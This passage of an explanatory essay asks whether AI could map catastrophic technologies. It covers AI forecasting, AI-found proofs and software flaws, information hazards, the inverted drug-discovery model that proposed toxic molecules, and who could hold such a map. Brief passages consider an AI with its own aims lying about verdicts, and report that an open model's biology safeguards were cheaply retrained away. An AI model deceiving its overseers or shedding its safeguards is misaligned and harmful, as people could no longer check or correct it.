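The strengths of AI forecasters may not help much with unprecedented technologies. A forecaster who works with an AI company argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI's main advantage is speed. It can do a week of research in half an hour, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. A catastrophic technology that nobody has built has no such record. Metaculus also tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for forecasting car deliveries, but the search for catastrophic technologies is a search for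 exceptions to it.

AI progress has been one of the exceptions. In early 2025 some researchers extended the trend on a software engineering test and predicted that scores would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent within a year. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, which is testimony from an industry body, calls that prediction largely on point. But in the summer of 2026, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of seven problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, in November. Alexander acknowledges that one such surprise is weak evidence against the forecasters, but adds that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In these cases, as in 1967, forecasters predicted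 a smooth trend better than a jump.

Two other abilities would matter for making a map. The first is answering conditional questions, since each entry says what would happen if somebody built a certain thing. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its researchers are now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which an experimenter can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. The second ability is thinking of the questions. Toby Shevlane, cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions about the future. The tournaments score only answers, so they don't test whether a system would have thought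 to ask about refrigerants and the ozone layer.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers have also asked whether a computer can predict findings that scientists have not yet made. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) trained a simple program on 3.3 million abstracts without teaching it any chemistry. The program represented each word as a point in space, with words used in similar contexts close together. The researchers then looked for materials that nobody had studied as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity, but whose names lay close to the word "thermoelectric".

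Researchers tested the method by retraining the program only on abstracts published before a given year, and repeated this for many different years. The program's top 50 suggestions were about eight times as likely to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years as materials picked at random from those not yet studied. This design let the researchers check long-range predictions without waiting, because the later studies already existed but were not in the program's training data. However, the test measured which materials scientists would study next, not which would work.

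The same approach could test whether AI can foresee hazards. Alexander's ideal experiment would use an AI with all knowledge of modern events removed. Researchers could ask a model trained only on writing from before 1930 to name dangers in the chemistry of its day, and see whether it named chlorofluorocarbons. They would have to ask without mentioning the ozone layer, since that would give the answer away. A model trained on so little text would also be much weaker than current ones, so a failure might only reflect that weakness.

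*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a test made from 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal. Experts wrote a second version of each abstract, with the same background and method but different results, and 15 language models and 171 neuroscientists had to pick the real one. The models were right 81 per cent of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. One of the researchers, Bradley Love, took the result as a sign that much of science is not truly novel but follows patterns already in the literature.

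Love's explanation suggests that the models should do worse on findings that break the pattern, which are the ones a mapmaker most needs. The format also made the task easier, because someone had already designed the experiment and narrowed the outcome to two possibilities. And 81 per cent accuracy is too low for identifying rare dangers. Suppose again that one technology in a thousand is catastrophic, and that an assessor is right 81 per cent of the time about both dangerous and harmless technologies. It would raise about 190 false alarms for each catastrophic technology it assessed, and miss nearly one catastrophic technology in five.

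Results from later studies vary a great deal by field. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the effects measured in 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when its training ended, so it was not recalling the results. This accuracy may not carry over to undiscovered substances, because language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what Americans think and little about how such substances behave.

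*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two proposed AI research methods would score better. The model was trained on 6,000 past comparisons and tested on 1,585 pairs published after its original training data ended. It was right 77 per cent of the time, while leading models without the extra training did no better than chance. Its accuracy fell to 64 per cent on unpublished ideas. In a smaller comparison on language-processing research, it scored 64 per cent, while human experts scored 49 per cent, about the same as chance.

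The natural sciences have proved harder to predict. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models answered between 14 and 26 per cent correctly, and human experts about 20 per cent. The experts' accuracy, however, rose from about 5 per cent on questions they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent however confident they were. These models therefore could not tell which cases were hard, as an AI system mapping dangerous technologies would need to do before it could mark those cases "undetermined".

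Some researchers predict directions of work instead of results. Gu and Krenn (2025), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, built a network of scientific concepts from more than 21 million papers and predicted which pairs of concepts, not yet joined in any paper, would become influential together. In most of their tests, when the model compared a pair that later became influential with one that did not, it ranked the influential pair higher more than 90 per cent of the time. A similar method could help find the combinations Nielsen worries about, in which moderately troubling discoveries together produce something much worse. But the model learned from citations, which do not measure how much harm a paper might enable.

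DARPA, the American military's research agency, runs a programme called Scientific Feasibility, which pays teams to develop automated ways of judging whether a technical claim is feasible. An AI looking for catastrophic technologies would need a similar ability to judge whether the technologies on its list could be built. The DARPA tools start from claims that somebody has already made, so they would not help with making the list.

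### Proving theorems

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), published in *Nature* in June 2026, describes a test of ten research problems that the competing systems had never seen. The best system solved six, short of what top mathematicians could do.

Five months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers, and it sharply limits the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and that he was presenting a complete argument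 before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He released the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Mathematicians accepted a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within about a day, although its 17 million lines of code were far more than anyone could read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains why. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann Hypothesis as experts had already written it down, not an easier statement that resembles it. Several independent checking programs, written in different languages, then accepted the proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*.

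AI is well suited to mathematics because it can try an enormous number of ideas, and a computer can reject the bad ones quickly and at almost no cost. In chemistry, testing a wrong guess can take weeks of laboratory work. A full test of a suspected black ball could itself cause a catastrophe.

A safety argument in Lean would still be worth having because it would remove almost all mistakes in calculation, one of the three ways Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail. It would not show whether the theory is complete or the model includes everything that matters. The checkers of the Riemann proof also had an agreed statement to compare it with, but nobody has an agreed formal statement of what it means for a technology to be unable to devastate civilisation.

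Bounding arguments are probably the best prospect for carrying this ability over to physics. Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines follows from a few physical assumptions by reasoning that a mathematician could formalise. If physicists could agree on similar assumptions about self-sustaining reactions in air, for example, an AI might prove limits that covered whole classes of devices at once. Any error would then most likely be in the assumptions, but people could debate a short list of those much more easily than 17 million lines of proof.

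### Finding flaws before attackers do

A software flaw can let an attacker steal data or shut down a hospital, and defenders want to find it first. Most software was written by people trying to avoid such flaws, so defenders are usually looking for dangers nobody intended.

The most informative test is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used software, and seven teams' systems looked for them without human help. The systems found 86 per cent of the planted flaws, up from 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier, and repaired 68 per cent, up from 25 per cent. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about 150 dollars per task.

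The organisers knew how many flaws they had hidden, so they could measure what share the systems missed, which none of the studies of technology forecasting could do. Finding 86 per cent of flaws is excellent for software, where every repair makes a program somewhat safer, but it would be inadequate for black balls. If there were 20 of them and an AI found each with 86 per cent probability, independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one would be about 95 per cent. The organisers also already understood the kinds of flaw they planted, and the systems might find a smaller share of unfamiliar kinds.

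AI systems have since found many flaws in widely used software. In July 2025 Google said that its system Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into billions of devices. According to Google, only attackers had known about the flaw, and Big Sleep found it in time to stop them from exploiting it. Google used some intelligence about the attackers' plans to guide the search. Another of its tools, CodeMender, also writes repairs, and the company contributed 72 of them to open-source projects in the tool's first six months. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2026), Google's testimony to Congress in June, describes how the same advances create opportunities for defenders and help attackers.

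That month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced hacking abilities would soon be broadly available. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged organisations to strengthen their defences at once. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI will not strengthen defenders automatically, because finding a flaw protects no one until someone has written a repair and users have installed it.

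Software has several features that make this search possible and that most technologies lack. The program already exists, and the searcher can read all of it. A tester can run a suspected flaw on an isolated computer and see within seconds whether it is real. Once someone has written a repair, it can be copied for free. With an uninvented technology, there is nothing to read, testing may be too dangerous, and there may be no repair. To repeat the success with software, a mapmaker would need a substitute for the isolated computer, such as a simulation that people had good reason to trust in conditions where it had not been tested.

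The encryption results of late 2026 come closer to the proposal, because they concern an attack that would need a machine nobody has built. Large quantum computers, if engineers can build them, could break much of the encryption now in use. Governments and companies have therefore begun to adopt replacements. Two of these, the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by unreleased versions of Claude. One describes a quantum method that solves some of these problems faster than any other known method, but only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. At the sizes in use, it is much slower than existing attacks, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic still rates the two standards among the strongest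 available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice they use. The other papers raised its confidence in another kind.

Anthropic sent the results to outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before it published them. Those cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of computation the attack needs "galactic" and advises everyone to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily. The group also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that one scheme can be replaced quickly. It expects other researchers to improve the attack soon.

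This case illustrates fairly well, on a small scale, what a technology map would have to do. An AI identified a possible danger years before anyone could exploit it, experts reviewed it privately, and defenders learned which of two alternatives looked safer. In July Anthropic had also disclosed a weakness in HAWK, a scheme that was still only a proposal. But cryptographers already knew what a quantum computer could do in principle, because physicists and computer scientists had worked out the theory decades earlier. They also had other encryption to fall back on. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, said such findings are hard to verify because the machines needed to test them do not exist yet, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

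Warning the public went less well. In the days before publication, an unexplained link led to speculation that AI had broken the encryption used by banks and messaging apps. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why people like him had been left to reassure everyone. Then on 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but did not name the systems affected (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026). In Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change their algorithms quickly. The agencies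 may have had good reason to leave out the details, but without those details most readers could not tell how worried to be.

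## Can a danger be studied without creating it?

The American agencies' vague warning about encryption was hard to misuse but also hard to act on, and anyone searching for catastrophic technologies would face the same trade-off. People need to learn of a harm early enough to prevent it, but a precise account of how it could happen might help someone cause it.

### Too early to know, too late to control

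David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the timing problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time everyone can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

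Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

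People could at least learn from the harm cars caused as it built up. With a black-ball technology, the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself, so knowledge of the danger is useful only if it comes earlier. Collingridge thought such early knowledge was out of reach because, like Popper, he held that nobody can predict the consequences of a new technology. He advised people to choose courses of action that are easy to correct, so that a mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply, and any harm it does is small and can be undone quickly.

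Croy objects that following this advice requires the predictions that Collingridge ruled out. Staying flexible costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, since nobody knew there would be any. Croy concludes that for most technologies, people can make partly reliable predictions in time to act on them. A technology map would have to rely on predictions like these.

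Collingridge's advice supports caution about a suspected black ball even without predictions, because people can later build a technology they wrongly avoided but cannot undo the end of civilisation. But applying this reasoning to every new technology would lead to a general halt, which Bostrom thinks would itself be a catastrophe.

Since 1980, managing technological risks has gone better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that governments have managed risks fairly well when they already understood how the harm occurs, even if the technology was new. For example, a new type of engine still emits pollutants that chemists know how to measure. The hardest cases involved newly discovered ways of causing harm, such as chlorofluorocarbons destroying ozone. This is another reason to search backwards from possible harms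 instead of starting from a list of inventions.

The article also discusses three cases in which some experts feared that research itself could cause a disaster: gene-splicing experiments in the early 1970s, work on making dangerous flu viruses spread more easily, and particle colliders. People knew very little about these risks but could control them unusually well, because a small number of researchers did the work and mostly depended on public money. Biologists paused the gene-splicing experiments, assessed the danger, and resumed under stricter laboratory rules, and nothing terrible happened. The article says this may have been good management, or it may have been luck, with the assessment little more than a ritual.

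### How true information does harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm. Many of the harms are trivial, such as learning the result of a football match before watching it. In other cases the information helps an enemy, such as a burglar who finds out where a family keeps its money and when no one will be home.

Information can be dangerous as specific data, such as the combination of a safe (a data hazard), or as a general idea without the details (an idea hazard). A thief who hears that a certain brand of safe can be opened without the combination may work out how, because he now knows that the effort could succeed. *ASI existential risk* describes a real case in which Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe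 it. McPhee published the remark in a book, prompting at least two people to develop plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, perhaps because the necessary material is hard to get.

An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Anyone walking down a street can see which houses have poor locks, but a newspaper list of the worst ones would still help burglars. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, so a short list of the most effective ones saves a lot of searching. The better defenders identify their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. A technology map would carry this risk however little technical detail it contained, because its purpose is to narrow an enormous number of possibilities to the few worst.

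Hiding the information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A sudden ban on an obscure field of research could have the same effect.

Progress in a field can create a development hazard without any enemy or leak, by giving people new abilities, some of which have bad effects. Bostrom notes that even medical advances that save infants can count if they contribute to overpopulation, though this does not make them bad on balance.

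He also explains why a country that is far ahead in military technology might do better to slow down. Suppose it can keep a lead of only about one generation of weapons before its secrets leak. If it invents new generations faster, the older secrets leak sooner, and both sides get more destructive weapons earlier. A superintelligence that mapped technologies many decades ahead would create a much larger gap between its knowledge and everyone else's. If secrets leak faster when the gap is wider, the map that looked furthest ahead would also be the hardest to keep secret.

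Bostrom says that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it rather than study less, because ignorance has its own, often greater, dangers. He likes to believe that research on catastrophic risks reduces them on balance, but he admits that it could do more harm than good.

### Recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen thinks the problem is more fundamental than how particular secrets are handled. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, cheap procedure that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people are likely to discover one eventually under present institutions, and that superintelligence would probably lead them to discover it sooner.

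Nielsen's argument starts from the observation that people can use the same understanding for different purposes. Someone who learns to control a system in order to improve it can very often use the same control to make it worse. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons, and he finds it hard to see how people could have had the benefits alone. In his words, "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use".

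People would want to build a superintelligence that seeks the truth without restriction, because true discoveries are useful. In *ASI existential risk* Nielsen argues that such a system would inevitably find dangerous truths close to the helpful ones, and might quickly uncover recipes for ruin that people would have taken centuries to find or never found. By 2026 he was suggesting that it might discover threats ten or a hundred times faster than people do. At a hundred times the human rate, it would discover a century's worth of threats in a year, while institutions would still change laws and safety measures at their usual speed.

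Nielsen admits that parts of the argument are rough. Turning a dial one way or the other describes much of biology well but nuclear weapons poorly, because they depend on a chain reaction crossing a threshold. He also considers it an open question about the universe whether deeper understanding produces more good than harm.

A system that understands the world deeply might not find the recipes for ruin. It could know the laws of physics without working out everything that follows from them, and Nielsen himself argues that almost all possible technologies will never be invented. An AI has limited time and must choose which questions to pursue. If it spent that time on cancer drugs and better batteries, it might come across very few of these recipes. This is less reassuring for the proposal to map catastrophic technologies, which would direct a superintelligence to look for them.

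The best answer is that an AI could recognise a danger and stop before working out the remaining details. Nielsen comes close to this when he says that superintelligence will have to help prevent "the discovery or deployment of civilization-ending technologies", though he doesn't explain how. Scientists have sometimes stopped like this. Several who were working towards mirror life helped publish the warning about it, and publicly gave up the work while the organism was still hypothetical. They only needed to understand enough to see why it might be disastrous.

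An AI might be better than a scientist at abandoning dangerous research, because it could be made to forget what it found. Its operators could record a one-word verdict, delete the reasoning and restore the system to its earlier state. They would have to be sure that no copy survived.

Even if the AI reports only whether technologies are dangerous, its answers can reveal a lot. Suppose it has mapped a million possible technologies, one of them catastrophic, and will tell a user whether any group he chooses contains the dangerous one. Each answer can halve the number of candidates, so twenty answers would identify it, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The operators would therefore have to limit the questions users can ask as well as what the answers contain. The AI would also have to stop its analysis before it produced a dangerous design, which is difficult when a reliable verdict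 can require something close to a finished one.

Having an AI stop before its research becomes dangerous offers no protection from AIs that don't stop. *ASI existential risk* argues that the most unrestricted AI is also the easiest to build, because "understand the world" is a clear goal, while the boundary between safe and dangerous truths depends on social agreement and keeps moving. It also cites a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that retraining an openly available language model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology cost only a few hundred dollars. That finding is good evidence against relying on safeguards in a model that anyone can download, but weaker evidence against relying on them in a system that stays in one guarded facility and answers only a few kinds of question.

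An AI that stopped early would also have to persuade people. Nielsen notes that the most direct way to convince someone of a catastrophic danger is to describe in detail how it would happen, which sensible people are reluctant to do. His January 2026 talk, which became *Which Future?*, included a section on particular viruses. He removed it from the published version, although all of it was public knowledge. He wrote that critics can dismiss a warning as vague if it lacks detail and as irresponsible if it has detail, but he still thought it better to leave the detail out.

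### Forty thousand molecules

In 2021 a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, showed how similar a search for safe things is to a search for dangerous ones. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to talk about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its scientists had spent decades using computers to improve health and had never considered the question.

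Researchers had software that proposed new molecules and penalised any that it predicted would be toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that they reversed this for a conference, so that the software rewarded toxicity. It proposed about 40,000 highly toxic molecules, in under six hours according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). These included a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic.

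The 40,000 molecules are only software predictions. The researchers made none of them, and nobody has tested how many of the predictions were right or how many of the molecules a chemist could make. But even if 99 per cent were wrong, 400 would remain. The researchers also warned that checks on companies that make chemicals to order were poor.

For a technology map, the reversal matters more than the number. Drug designers model toxicity in order to avoid it, but a more accurate model is also more useful to someone who wants toxic molecules. A system that scored every possible technology for danger would have the same weakness, because anyone who gained control of it could ask for the highest scores instead of the lowest.

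Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues knew that publishing their study was itself an attention hazard. They remarked that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. They published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* anyway, to warn other companies that had never considered the problem. They recommended that developers give users access through a controlled interface, and that a hotline be set up for reporting misuse. They later briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Publishing seems defensible because the method was a small change to a common kind of software, so others could easily have thought of it. The argument would be much weaker for a danger that nobody else was likely to discover.

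### Hunting for pandemic viruses

In October 2021 the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) announced DEEP VZN (Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses), a five-year, 125-million-dollar programme to look for dangerous viruses before they reached people. Washington State University would lead it. Researchers would sample wild animals in several countries, search for unknown viruses in a few families that had caused serious outbreaks, and identify those that most threatened people. They expected to find between 8,000 and 12,000 new viruses.

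Supporters argued that most new epidemics start in animals, so it makes sense to study animal viruses. If scientists knew which viruses were most dangerous, they could begin work on vaccines and tests, and governments could watch the places where people were most likely to be infected. The viruses already exist, and some will probably infect people whether or not anyone studies them.

Some virologists doubted that the search would work. Animals carry far more viruses than laboratories could ever study, and very few of them will cause an epidemic. In 2018 the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued that governments should watch for new infections in people instead. A technology map would face the same problem of finding a few dangerous cases among many harmless ones.

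Esvelt thought that finding a virus that could cause a pandemic would be worse than failing to find one, because publishing its genetic sequence would in effect give the virus to everyone with the skills to make it. Someone acting deliberately could start outbreaks in several places at once, whereas a natural outbreak begins in one. The fieldwork and laboratory work could also infect the researchers. His argument depends on how many people have the skills to make the virus and whether any of them would use those skills.

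USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, two years after announcing it, following warnings from biosecurity experts and some government officials. No one has compared the outbreaks such a programme would have prevented with those it might have caused, so the scientific argument remains unsettled.

American rules have focused on a different kind of research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. The government stopped funding some of this work in October 2014, then lifted the pause in December 2017 and required a special review of risky proposals instead. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. An executive order of 5 May 2025 then ended federal funding for dangerous work of this kind in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the administration considered inadequate. The order also suspended other such research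 until a new policy was ready, required officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, and called for a plan to cover research that receives no federal money.

These measures mainly concern changing a virus. They have largely not covered collecting wild viruses and reading their genes, although Esvelt's argument applies whether a scientist finds a dangerous virus or makes one. A technology map would fall into a similar gap, because a superintelligence that identified a catastrophic technology on paper would not have made or modified anything.

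### When is study worth the risk?

A simple calculation shows what the disputes about molecules and viruses depend on. Suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 1 if it is harmless, that there is a 1 per cent chance that it is catastrophic, and that a catastrophe would cost 1,000. Building it without study has an expected value of

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ −9.

Banning it has a value of 0. The remaining choice is to study it, build it if it proves harmless, and otherwise leave it alone. Suppose that the study costs 0.05 and always gives the right answer, but that studying a catastrophic technology has a 2 per cent chance of triggering the loss, through an accident, a leak or misuse of the findings. The expected value is then

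0.99 − 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 0.74.

Studying first is the best choice here if the chance t that the study triggers the catastrophe is below 9.4 per cent. The value of studying first is 0.94 − 10t, which falls to zero at that threshold. Above it, banning the technology without study is better.

The picture changes as the potential loss grows:

| Loss if catastrophic | Build without study | Study first, 2% trigger chance | Highest trigger chance at which study pays |
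|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 94% |
| 1,000 | −9 | 0.74 | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | −99 | −1.06 | 0.94% |
| 100,000 | −999 | −19 | 0.094% |

If a study has a 2 per cent chance of triggering the catastrophe, it is the best choice when the possible loss is between about 5 and 4,700 times the value of an ordinary useful invention. Below that range the study is not worth doing, and above it the study is too dangerous. The end of civilisation would surely be a far greater loss than 4,700 such inventions, so on these assumptions risky methods are too dangerous for studying the technologies that people most need to understand.

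Theory and simulation could change this by lowering the trigger chance. The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere did their calculation on paper, which could not have started a fire. If such methods reduced the trigger chance from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent, studying a technology with a potential loss of 100,000 would again be worth 0.74. Most of the remaining danger would come from the findings, which could leak.

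A safer method may also be less accurate, which the calculation has so far ignored. Suppose a laboratory study has a 2 per cent trigger chance and never misses a danger, while a simulation has a 0.1 per cent trigger chance but wrongly clears one catastrophic technology in ten. If the loss is 1,000, the laboratory study is worth 0.74 and the simulation about −0.07. Wrongly clearing a catastrophic technology is almost as bad as triggering the disaster, because people will go on to build it.

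The chance that a dangerous finding causes the loss also grows the longer the finding exists. If that chance were 0.2 per cent a year, the total would reach 2 per cent after ten years and pass 9.4 per cent after about fifty. A study that looked worthwhile at first could prove to be a mistake decades later. Whether people can keep findings safe for that long depends on who holds them.

Banning a technology also carries risk. If there were a 5 per cent chance that someone elsewhere would build it despite the ban, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5. This makes study look better than the table suggests, because a ban backed by evidence is probably easier to maintain than one based on suspicion. The case for study is strongest when others are likely to find the technology soon anyway, and weakest when the study would reveal something that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

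Collingridge would have rejected this calculation because he thought that people facing a new technology decide in ignorance, without probabilities to multiply. That is a fair criticism of any single answer, since nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent or one in a million, and the researchers who estimate the trigger chance usually want to do the study. But Croy's reply to Collingridge applies here too: even a decision to be cautious needs some view of how likely and how severe the mistakes are. The calculation is better used to find which numbers would change the decision than to make it.

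### Learning from use

People usually learn about a technology's harms by using it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how quickly society should adopt a technology, such as generative AI, that speeds up growth but might also cause a disaster through misuse. In the model, society learns about the danger over time. They find that it should generally adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as good news about its safety accumulates. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because there is more to lose. Companies that do not pay for all the damage adopt the technology too quickly.

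Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), which considers harms that people discover only by using the technology. Waiting then teaches them nothing, so faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it once they see a problem.

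The two models conflict less than they seem to, because each fits a different kind of harm. Gans's argument fits harms that show up in small amounts and stop when people stop using the technology. If the loss of 1,000 grew in proportion to use, a trial at 1 per cent of full scale would put 10 at risk. With the same 1 per cent chance of danger and a cost of 0.05, a trial that always revealed the harm would be worth about 0.84, slightly more than the risky study. But if the first use could cause the whole loss, the trial would be worth about −9, roughly the same as building the technology outright.

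Acemoglu and Lensman's caution is better suited to a black ball, but waiting helps only if something other than use reveals the danger. For a technology that could end civilisation on first use, that information would have to come from theory, simulation or experiments too small to cause the harm. A trial can miss even a gradual harm if it appears late. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, would have passed any trial shorter than several decades.

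## Who could hold the map, and who could check it?

A list of catastrophic technologies would also be a guide for anyone who wanted to build one. Keeping the list secret reduces this danger but stops outsiders from checking it.

### Possible holders

If a company built the superintelligence that drew the map, it might hold the map by default. Something similar happened on a small scale in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the company restricted access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple. This gave important software makers time to repair their products, but one company chose who got the advantage. A company with a technology map could sell early warnings or declare a competitor's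 product too dangerous to build. Thieves could steal the map, and a government could demand it.

A state could guard the map better and turn a warning into law. But states have enemies, and the governments that learned in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible started trying to build one. A state that held the map alone might see an opportunity in a weapon that made a first strike safe. Even if it built nothing on the map, its rivals could not be sure of that and might start their own searches.

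Other countries would probably trust an international body more, since it would have no army to equip. Its weakness is that its members would want copies. Suppose five governments each held the full map, and each had a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it over some period, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

Alternatively, the AI could keep the map to itself and give people only verdicts. No official could then sell or lose the map. But if the AI had aims of its own, only it would know how to build the most dangerous technologies possible, and nobody could tell whether it was lying. Honest mistakes would also be harder to find. Deleting the AI's reasoning after each verdict would protect against leaks but destroy the evidence that a later reviewer needed.

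### Telling a true warning from a false one

If a government announced that nobody may pursue a certain line of chemistry and that it could not safely explain why, outsiders could not tell from the announcement alone whether the warning was true. The government might instead have made a mistake, wanted to hold back a foreign industry, or believed a deceptive AI.

Security researchers know a milder form of this problem. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes the dilemma of an analyst who finds a flaw in critical software. Telling the public could harm the software's users, but telling only the vendor lets the vendor ignore the flaw. When Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do, it withheld the details of most of the flaws found because over 99 per cent had not yet been repaired. Secrecy about software flaws is usually temporary. Once users have installed a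 repair, the finder can publish the evidence, and people can learn whose warnings to trust. If a catastrophic technology has no defence, the evidence has to stay secret, so the holder of the map could never build a public record on the cases that matter most.

Independent AI systems could try to refute each verdict inside a sealed facility, and only the outcome would leave. The most useful critic would be an AI built by someone who would lose from a ban on the technology, such as a country whose industry depended on it. But every critic has to see the dangerous reasoning, so each one becomes another system that holds it.

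A panel of experts with security clearance could also review the evidence, as the committee of physicists did with fission papers in 1940. Secrecy can affect their judgement over time. Nielsen cites Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg observed that people who gain access to secrets first feel foolish for not having known them, then think everyone without access is a fool, and eventually cannot learn from outsiders. Replacing the panel's members regularly would help, but it would increase the number of people who know the secrets.

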